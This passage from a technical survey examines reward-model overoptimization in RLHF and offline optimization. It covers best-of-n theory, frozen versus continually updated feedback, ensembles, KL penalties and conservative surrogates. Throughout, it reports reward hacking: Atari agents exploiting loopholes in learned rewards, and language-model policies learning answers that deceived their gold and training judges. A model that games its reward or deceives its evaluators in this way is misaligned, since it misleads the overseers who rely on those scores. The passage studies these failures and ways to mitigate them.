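The usual way of scoring these methods can hide the problem. On Design-Bench, a set of tasks from chemistry, biology and robotics, each method proposes 128 designs. The benchmark scores them all with the true objective and reports the best and median scores. If only 2% of a method's proposals are good, it still has a 92% chance of including at least one good design among the 128. Yu and colleagues report that their method's best designs averaged 1.705 across six tasks, barely above the next-best method's 1.687, but they report a much larger improvement in the median. Yao and colleagues object that such evaluations often allow more queries than would be feasible in practice, especially in medicine.

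Planning with a learned world model fails in a similar way. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), optimized action sequences push the model into situations that were rare in its training data, and small prediction errors then accumulate from step to step.

The gold-model experiments and the design benchmarks show that optimizers exploit frozen surrogates, but neither included matching runs with fresh feedback, so they don't show that new measurements would have prevented it. Gao and colleagues calculate how much such feedback might help under simplifying assumptions, but they don't test it.

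### When the true objective keeps rising

An inaccurate reward model doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. The ranking is still perfect, and best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive a general condition. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at percentile u of the proxy score, with u running from 0 to 1. The average true value of the answer that best-of-N selects is then

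V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the factor N · u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight near u = 1. When N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the proxy's scores. V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. If V(N) falls at large N, then Q falls near u = 1, which means the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring just below them.

Whether Q starts to fall depends largely on the tails of the reward model's errors, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result would suggest. When *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated independent normal errors, the true value kept rising up to 65,536 draws. With heavier tails, it can fall back toward the average, as in the AISC team's simulation. Gui and colleagues add that even normal errors can make the selected answer worse than a random one if the errors are largest for bad answers.

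The decline may also exist but lie beyond the range of the experiment. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect ones vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

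n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.2 instead of 1.5, it happens at about 270,000 draws. An experiment with a few hundred draws would show a decline in the first case and steady improvement in the second, though the two reward models differ only slightly.

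Gui and colleagues looked for declines in real data, including 65 combinations of task and learned reward model with 32 answers per prompt. They found few, all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, none of four reward models showed a reliable decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The decline largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the missing question, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format caused the failure more than the missing information did.

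These are mild tests, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 for best-of-32 and about 4.5 for best-of-256. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws to reach that divergence.

Some frozen judges also remained usable through longer training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first lost an average of 60 Elo points between the peak and the end, compared with 130 for those trained against reasoning judges. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against either of the two largest non-reasoning judges (8 and 14 billion parameters) was still at or near its peak after 460 steps. The gold judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning and came from the same family of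 models, so it may have shared some of these judges' errors. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that experiments with a gold model give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Liu and colleagues' results with reasoning judges show how large the underestimate can be. Unlike Raychev and colleagues, they trained these judges on the gold judge's written reasoning, and the resulting policies earned very high gold scores. But the policies had learned a kind of answer that deceived both the gold judge and the training judges. On a public creative-writing benchmark judged by another model, the same kind of answer placed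 an 8-billion-parameter policy above much stronger commercial models.

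## Does fresh feedback during training repair the errors?

Several experiments have compared a frozen reward model with one updated with new judgments while the policy trains. In video games, continuing feedback kept agents from exploiting the reward model for long. In language models, it greatly reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover when the reward model improved.

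### Frozen and continuing feedback in video games

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on simulated robots and Atari games. A program judged the clips, choosing whichever earned more of the true reward. In the standard version it compared clips throughout training, and in the other version it made all its comparisons at the start. Both versions used about the same number of comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, but the difference in timing changed which behavior they covered.

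The agents with only early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally kept repeating. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behavior kept changing after the comparisons ended, and that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very little scoring.

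A frozen reward model might still work if it had better data. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), again mostly with a program as the judge. Their agents learned from recordings of expert play and from up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps. The new agent benefited from all the comparisons from the start, while the original agent had spent most of its training with fewer.

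The frozen reward model did not give significantly better results than continuing feedback in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the results were much worse, because the new agents found loopholes that greatly raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen these three games because they are hard to explore. An agent in such a game sees only a small part of the possible states, which fits the idea that the reward models failed where they lacked coverage.

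Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. When feedback continues and an agent starts to use a loophole often, clips of it appear in the next sample, the judge rates them poorly, and the reward model's score for that behavior falls. Even with continuing feedback, game scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the judge made mistakes.

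This corrects the model in the same way as the sensor reading in the far corner of the building, but Ibarz and colleagues didn't need an uncertainty estimate to choose which clips to label. They picked clips at random, because choosing those on which several reward models disagreed had not helped and had slowed the updates. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement made some results worse. Random clips can be enough because training already leads the agent to whatever the reward model overrates.

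### Repairs that hold only where the policy went

An agent can perform well even if its reward model is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot with continuing feedback, froze the resulting reward model, and used it to train new robots from scratch. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first robot practiced between rounds of feedback, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice, the first robot performed better but the new robots performed worse.

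The comparisons may explain this. When the first robot trained for 8 million steps, it quickly learned to run well, so nearly all the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good examples gives poor guidance to an untrained robot, whose early behavior is far from anything in the data. They did not see the same effect in a simpler grid world, so it may depend on the task.

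GP-UCB's queries also cluster around the maximum and leave the surrogate uncertain elsewhere. This does no harm in Bayesian optimization, which aims to find a good point, not to learn the whole function. It matters if engineers want to reuse the reward model for a different policy or a longer training run. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used rounds of comparisons to correct faulty hand-written rewards, then trained on the corrected rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually got worse in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes.

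### Why the new judgments have to come from new places

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers. If the reward model can't represent the true objective exactly, training finds the version that best fits those answers, but a different version may better fit the answers the policy gives later.

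The earlier example with answer length shows how this works. True quality was 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, and a reward model that could only draw straight lines learned 0.52 + 2.5x from answers of 50, 75 and 100 words. A million more answers of those lengths would give the same line. Now suppose that the policy has moved to long answers, and that people judge new ones of 300, 325 and 350 words, whose true qualities are 3, 2.44 and 1.75. What the reward model learns depends on how engineers use the new data:

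| Reward model | Data | Learned score | Length it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Old answers only | 0.52 + 2.5x | As long as possible |
| Straight line | New answers only | 10.52 − 2.5x | As short as possible |
| Straight line | Old and new | 2.40 at every length | None |
| Parabola | Old and new | 4x − x² | 200 words, the true best |

If engineers keep only the newest data, the policy will move back to short answers, the next refit will restore the first line, and the policy can keep swinging between short and long answers indefinitely. Keeping all the data stops the swinging, but a straight line still can't find the best length. The parabola can, but it also needs the new data. If each judgment has a random error of 0.1, the three old lengths determine the curvature, which is really −1, only to within about 2, which is too imprecise to tell whether quality rises or falls for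 long answers. With all six lengths, the uncertainty drops to about 0.08.

### Four rounds of relabeling

Wolf and colleagues studied repeated feedback in language models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. They ran the basic procedure for four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts and trained a new reward model, which stayed fixed until the next round.

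In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar KL divergences, as long as each round restarted the policy from its original starting point. The reward model's scores came closer to the gold model's each round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. Even in the last round, the scores diverged again when the policy moved far enough from its starting point.

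The best version trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far. By round four it had 4,000 instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage may come from having more data, whatever the source. Another version used only the latest 1,000 comparisons in each round. It did less well than the best version, but it also avoided the collapse. Because it never had more comparisons than in round one, this improvement must have come from judging the answers of a policy that had already trained against a reward model. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers would help separate the two effects more precisely.

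Unlike the straight-line example, the version with only the latest data did not swing from one extreme to another. A neural network is much more flexible than a straight line, and new answers from a language model still resemble the old ones in many ways.

### Why the policy may stay bad

Restarting the policy in every round discards what it has learned, except what the reward model retains. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the latest policy. That policy overoptimized in the early rounds, and its average gold score then stayed at or below zero throughout rounds three and four. A version that handled the comparisons the same way but restarted the policy improved in every round.

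Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's answers becoming less varied during long training. A better reward model can favor better answers, but the policy has to produce some of them before training can make them more common. They also tried starting each round from weights partway between those at the beginning and end of the previous round. Performance then improved steadily on average, but the runs with the worst overoptimization didn't recover.

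Standard Bayesian optimization doesn't have this problem, because it can choose any point in any round. In the earlier example, the optimizer went straight back to A after the bad reading at B. A policy can only move gradually from where it is, so repairing the reward model alone doesn't repair the policy. Developers also need a copy of the policy saved before the damage.

It is also unclear whether repeated rounds must converge. Wolf and colleagues describe a reward model as stable if training a policy against it and then refitting the reward model to that policy's answers gives back the same reward model. An existing theorem shows that repeated refitting quickly approaches a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, but reinforcement learning often violates this condition.

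Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their repair method with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that learned a reward model from scratch. In several simulations, that version's performance fluctuated or got worse as it received more comparisons, because small changes in the learned reward caused large changes in behavior. A developer who can't measure the true objective wouldn't know when to stop adding comparisons.

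### How a round of relabeling differs from a query

Relabeling usually has no equivalent of the σ term in GP-UCB. The judge compares random samples of the policy's answers, and the reward model gives each answer a single score with no standard deviation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this sampling passive because it relies entirely on the policy's randomness to find informative answers.

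*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that comes closer to querying the true objective. Its reward model produces 100 slightly different estimates of every score. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, and the system requests a judgment on the pair about which the estimates disagree most. Suppose half of the estimates give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The judge's choice will show which half is closer. If all 100 estimates put the chance at 50%, the outcome is equally hard to predict, but the estimates have no disagreement for the judge to settle.

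The task in one prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

| | GP-UCB | Wolf and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments before each update | 1 | 1,000 | 64 |
| Choice of what to judge | Highest mean plus uncertainty | Random answers from the latest policy | The two of 16 answers with the most disagreement |
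| Result of a judgment | A noisy value of f | Which of two answers is better | Which of two answers is better |
| Measure of uncertainty | σ(x), from an exact formula | None in the main version | Spread of 100 estimates |
| Proven limit on regret | Yes, under the theorem's assumptions | No | No |

Comparisons, unlike values, don't reveal a flaw that both answers share, because under the Bradley–Terry model the result depends only on the difference between their scores. If the policy begins every answer with the same needless apology, comparing its answers with each other won't reveal that the apology is a mistake. In Wolf and colleagues' rounds, both answers in a pair came from the same policy, so the judge never directly compared a new policy's answers with an older one's.

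Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by comparing the latest policy's behavior with that of a reference policy, which can be quite bad. When the judge and the original hand-written reward disagree about which behavior is better, their method favors lowering the reward of the behavior the judge rejected over raising the reward of the one it chose. This suits errors that come from overestimates. After two updates, the method outperformed every competitor in three of four simulations and matched the best one in the fourth.

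Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that regret grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the method sometimes chooses comparisons for their uncertainty. Their experiments omit that uncertainty rule because it would have been impractical to compute, so the bound doesn't apply to those results.

Other methods build optimism into online RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop that adds one comparison from the latest policy, refits the reward model to all the comparisons, and updates the policy. The refit minimizes

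ℓ(r) − α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) measures how badly a reward function r fits the comparisons, J*(r) is the highest value that a policy could reach if r were correct, and α sets the balance. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, it therefore prefers those that promise more, much as GP-UCB prefers points with a high upper limit. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead adds a bonus for answers in regions where past comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty, and proves a regret bound that becomes tighter on easier problems.

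### How much the choice of judgments can save

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting judgments for a 9-billion-parameter language model, using a much larger reward model to simulate human choices:

1. The offline version judged only the starting policy's answers and trained one reward model.
2. The periodic version collected 25,600 judgments at a time, each time from the latest policy, and then retrained both models from their starting points.
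3. The online version updated both models after every 64 judgments.
4. The last version was also online, but chose the pairs with the most disagreement.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline version. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, the fourth reached a quality that the offline version needed more than 200,000 to match. Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold advantage at a million judgments, but that is much less certain because it requires extending the offline curve to a billion judgments, 5,000 times as many as they tried.

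These results show how good a policy a given number of judgments can produce, not how to prevent a collapse. In the offline version, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the copy that scored best with the simulated judge on separate test prompts, which avoided most of the damage from training too long. A developer could do the same with real people, but would need new judgments of the trained policy's answers.

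Fresh judgments alone did not keep online training stable either. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapse after some training. In their system, the training signal for an answer is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the other answer, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance gets 0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse. This changes how the policy learns without making the reward model more accurate, so wrong scores were probably not the only cause of the collapse.

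### One repair followed by another freeze

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to find a reward model's flaws once, fix them, and then train without further feedback, using a model for mental health counseling. They trained a policy, had a language model list the bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and made about 15,000 new pairs that favored answers without those habits. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, trained a new reward model, froze it, and trained a policy against it.

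The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The new policy developed mostly different bad habits. The old and new reward models scored almost the same on a standard accuracy test (78.48% and 78.61%), which gave little reason to expect any change.

This shows that fixing one set of errors can leave others for the policy to find, but it isn't a fair test of fresh human judgment because people did not judge the new pairs. The preferred answer in each pair had to avoid the listed habits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. Some of the old model's errors may therefore have entered the new data as if they were judgments, much as Kriging Believer uses its own predictions as readings.

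Baldo and colleagues had more success when the corrections continued during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers and could propose one new habit to penalize. A second model checked every answer for the currently penalized habits, and each one it found lowered the reward by 0.5. With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew in the same way until the system added a penalty for that opening and began lowering the reward for such replies.

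In the last quarter of training, the average counseling score was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. In a separate test on creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0. Penalties also raised the policy's peak score, so they did more than prevent the later decline. Most of this feedback was about whether an answer had a particular flaw, and it came from language models rather than people. It partially substituted for querying the true objective because it covered new kinds of answers as the policy began to produce them.

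### What developers do in practice

Developers of large language models have used repeated rounds of feedback for years. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant introduced these rounds to RLHF for language models, to deal with a shortage of data on high-scoring answers. McKinney and colleagues note that the reward model in that work predicted human choices less accurately as the answers' scores rose. Anthropic restarted the policy from its original starting point in each round, which later proved the most robust option in Wolf and colleagues' tests. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* lists Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems that have used repeated online feedback.

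*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a chatbot product. Its developers made fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, with seven before the launch and eight after. They tracked progress with human comparisons, reward-model metrics, and experiments that showed different versions to different users. Engagement kept improving, though it may not be what users or developers ultimately want. There was no matching version with a frozen reward model, so we can't tell how much the fresh feedback contributed to the product's progress.

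For some tasks, developers now replace learned reward models with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Baldo and colleagues describe this shift and report that training can continue much longer with such rewards. Every answer gets its own measurement, as every chosen point does in GP-UCB. Counseling and creative writing have no such check, so developers still rely on learned scores there and have to decide how often to collect new judgments.

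## Can caution replace fresh feedback?

When new judgments cost too much, an optimizer can avoid the points where its surrogate is unreliable instead of measuring them. A pessimistic rule does this by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each prediction, whereas GP-UCB adds it. The pessimistic rule's guarantee needs no further queries, but it is only useful if the existing data cover a good point.

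### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose that f(x) lies within wσ(x) of μ(x) at every point, where w does the job of √β in GP-UCB. The pessimistic rule picks the point x̂ with the highest value of μ(x) − wσ(x). Then:

- f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − wσ(x̂), because the interval at x̂ contains f(x̂).
- μ(x̂) − wσ(x̂) ≥ μ(x*) − wσ(x*), because the rule chose x̂ over x*.
- μ(x*) − wσ(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2wσ(x*), because the interval at x* contains f(x*).

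Chaining these gives f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2wσ(x*), so the regret is at most 2wσ(x*).

The limit for the optimistic rule was 2wσ(x̂), which depends on the uncertainty at the chosen point and shrinks when the optimizer queries that point. The limit for the pessimistic rule depends instead on σ at the best point, so a badly overrated point can do little damage wherever it is. But the location of the best point is unknown, and pessimism doesn't encourage the exploration needed to find it.

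The points A, B and C from the earlier examples show both effects. With w = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at A, the scores are:

| Point | Prediction | σ | True value | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Without queries, the optimistic rule picks B and loses 1.5 in every round. The pessimistic rule picks A and loses 0.3, well within its limit of 2. But no value of w would make it pick C, because C has a lower prediction and a larger standard deviation than A. Allowing the pessimistic rule to query wouldn't change this, because readings at A would raise A's lower bound from 0.6 toward 0.7 and widen its lead over C. Collecting data therefore calls for an optimistic rule, even though a pessimistic one suits a final choice.

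*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that x* can be replaced by any other point. The pessimistic choice is therefore nearly as good as the best option that the data cover well, even if the data don't include the best option overall. For policies, the paper measures coverage by the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often the data do. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio. Pessimism needs the ratio to be small for one good policy, whereas choosing by predictions alone needs it to be small for every policy the optimizer might pick. In a task with two possible actions at each of 20 steps, where every sequence of actions is a policy, some policy has a ratio of at least a million however one collects the data.

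Too much caution also does harm. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that the best degree of pessimism generally lies between none and the maximum. In the example, the rule avoids B when w is above 0.78. But if we add a mediocre option with many readings, a prediction of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the rule prefers it to A once w exceeds 6.25.

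All of this assumes the intervals contain f. A Gaussian process with the right kernel provides such intervals, but a neural network normally outputs a single score. The practical methods therefore replace wσ with another signal that a prediction may be too high.

### Lowering predictions where the search leads

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* builds the caution into the surrogate. During training, the method starts from designs in the data and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current version of the network. Predictions are likely to be inflated where these searches end, so training pushes them down. It also pushes up the predictions for designs in the data, to avoid lowering everything. The network minimizes

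½ · (average squared error on the data) + α · (average prediction where the searches end − average prediction on the data),

where a larger α means more caution. The final search starts from the best design in the data and also takes 50 steps, so that it stays where training has lowered the predictions. The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, predictions at the points the search finds are on average no higher than the true values.

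In the answer-length example, the search took twelve steps up a line with a slope of 2.5 and went from 100 words to 400. The extra term flattens the line, which shortens each step. With a slope of 0.83, the search would end at 200 words, the true best length, and with a slope of zero it would stay at 100. But noisy judgments of answers between 50 and 100 words aren't enough to determine how much to flatten the line.

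The paper compared the method with others on seven Design-Bench tasks. The table gives normalized scores averaged over the tasks:

| Method | Best of 128 designs | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.750 | 0.464 |
| Ascent on the mean of an ensemble | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| Ascent on the minimum of an ensemble | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Bayesian optimization without new queries | 0.629 | 0.478 |
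| Conservative objective models | 0.985 | 0.590 |

Conservative models came first on both measures. They were also less sensitive to the number of search steps. Plain gradient ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse with more, and a developer who can't measure f has no way to pick that number.

The results for individual tasks are more mixed. On three tasks (a superconductor, an ant-like robot and a controller for a hopping robot), the median conservative design was worse than the best design already in the data. On the superconductor task, plain gradient ascent had a better median than the conservative method, 0.476 against 0.386, so the conservative method missed real gains.

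Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, which compared methods on four Design-Bench tasks, three of them among those seven. For the ant-like robot, the best conservative design scored 0.897 and the best from plain ascent scored 0.303. On two DNA sequence design tasks, conservative models did slightly worse than plain ascent, scoring 0.955 against 0.980 on one and 0.645 against 0.651 on the other.

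Dao and colleagues object that the method lowers predictions only at inputs that a short search reaches, which are a small part of the unfamiliar region. They instead penalize surrogates whose predictions change a lot when their parameters change slightly. Adding this penalty to eleven existing methods improved the best design in 35 of 44 cases, usually by a small amount. For conservative models, it helped on two tasks and hurt on two, always by less than 0.01.

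### Asking several reward models

Disagreement among reward models can also serve as a substitute for σ. Engineers train several models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine them from earlier work by Coste and colleagues: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

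The models need a common scale first. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one model can score every answer five points higher than another and fit the data equally well. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward-model uncertainty, recommends a training term that centers scores around zero. Without it, the spread between the models partly reflects these arbitrary offsets.

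Suppose that three models score three answers as follows, and that the last rule subtracts the variance once:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Oddly formatted | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 1 |
| Needlessly apologetic | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1 |

One model greatly overrates the odd formatting. That answer still ranks above the plain one by mean score, but not under the two cautious rules. All three models overrate the apology by about the same amount, so every rule selects it.

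Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much each kind of error matters. Write the error of model j as c + u_j, where c is common to all J models and the u_j are independent. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Adding models shrinks the part that comes from u but leaves c unchanged. The second formula doesn't contain c, so the models' predictions can be close together and still all be wrong.

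If the average correlation between the models' errors is ρ, then J models are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the tests measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise appears as an error shared by all the models.

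*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more hopeful result for ensembles of unbiased reward models. As the number of models n grows, the true value of the resulting policy approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. But the paper warns that engineers often train all members from the same base model, which may correlate their errors. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training, though all members still shared some failures.

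An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent models allows somewhat more optimization than a single model. If v is the variance of the average score's error and the errors have normal-like tails, the expected loss from picking the top-scoring of K answers is at most 2√(2v · log K). Dividing v by 1.5 allows log K to be 1.5 times as large without changing this bound. An optimizer that could safely choose among 32 answers with one reward model could therefore choose among about 180 with the ensemble.

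Afrin and Shihab measured a modest gain from combining reward models. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and about 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean score of five models for 12, and their minimum score for 13. Compared with the average single model, the mean of five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the mean.

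### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL penalty in standard RLHF is also a form of pessimism. It replaces σ with log(π/π₀), a rough measure of how far the policy has moved beyond the starting policy's answers, which make up the comparison data. It doesn't require an ensemble or an estimate of the reward model's error.

How much the penalty protects depends heavily on its strength, λ. A policy that exactly maximizes score − λ · log(π/π₀) gives each answer a probability proportional to

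π₀(answer) · exp(score/λ).

Suppose the starting policy gives some bad answer once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it one point above all the others. With λ = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, and gives almost no other answer. With λ = 0.1, the factor is only about 22,000, and the bad answer appears about 2% of the time. A real training run usually stops well short of this optimum, but a small change in λ can still determine whether a given error matters.

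The penalty depends only on how the probability of an answer has changed, so it would hold back an excellent rare answer as strongly as a bad one with the same score. It also does nothing about the reward model's errors on answers the starting policy already gives often.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this trade-off on a summarization task, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Changing λ from its default of 0.05 improved the gold score. Moving the anchor partway through training, so that the penalty measured distance from the policy at that point instead of the original one, improved it more. With the reward model unchanged, this raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary from 59.6% to 67.5%. Moving the anchor weakens the penalty, so the standard penalty had been stopping the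 policy while the frozen reward model could still guide it to better summaries.

### Reweighting the old judgments

The main proposal of the same paper is to retrain the reward model for the current policy without asking anyone for new judgments. The aim is to fit the answers that the policy gives now, not those it gave at the start. The correction counts each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to produce it:

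weight = [π(answer 1) · π(answer 2)] / [π₀(answer 1) · π₀(answer 2)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to give each answer in a pair, that pair gets a weight of nine. After some reinforcement learning, the method recomputes the weights and retrains the reward model on the same comparisons. It then moves the KL anchor to the current policy and resumes training.

With unlimited data, the weights give the same reward model as fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers would. With limited data, they can only change how much each existing data point counts. In the answer-length example, giving all the weight to the 75- and 100-word answers lowers the line's slope from 2.5 to 2.25. The true slope at 300 words is −2, and no weighting of the three lengths in the data would give the line a negative slope.

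The weights also become unmanageable for long texts. If the current policy makes every token in two 100-token answers 10% more likely, the weight for the pair is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and a few pairs like that would outweigh the rest of the data. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the language experiments, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02. They describe this as accepting some bias to reduce variance, but it weights the comparisons almost equally.

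The method nevertheless did well. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to the reference answers:

| Experiment | Standard RLHF | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1-billion-parameter policy | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, 6.9-billion-parameter policy | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, 1-billion-parameter policy | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
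| Summaries, labeled and judged by GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0 | 62.9 | 70.4 |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. Most of the improvement also came from moving the anchor rather than from the weights. In the test where moving the anchor alone reached 67.5%, the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Retraining with nearly equal weights may account for the remaining few points, but one run is not enough to rule out chance.

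The paper also tests a rival method that has the current policy write new answers, labels them artificially and retrains the reward model on them. On the 1-billion-parameter summarization task, this method averaged 57.1%, below standard RLHF, and its results varied widely between runs. As with Kriging Believer, adding new points without real measurements did not reliably correct the surrogate.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

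Each of these methods relies on an estimate of where the reward model is wrong, and that estimate comes from the same data and models that produced the errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on such estimates for ensembles. If we add any function h(x) to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement between models. The scores are therefore equally consistent with apologies being good and with all the models overrating them. Without further assumptions, only an outside measurement of quality can show which is true.

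The other methods have the same gap. Conservative objective models rely on where the search goes, the KL penalty on how unusual an answer has become, and reweighting on which old answers the policy now favors. These are all facts about the optimizer and its data. By all these measures, a new protein that is truly better can look identical to one that the surrogate overrates, so the method has to discourage both or allow both.

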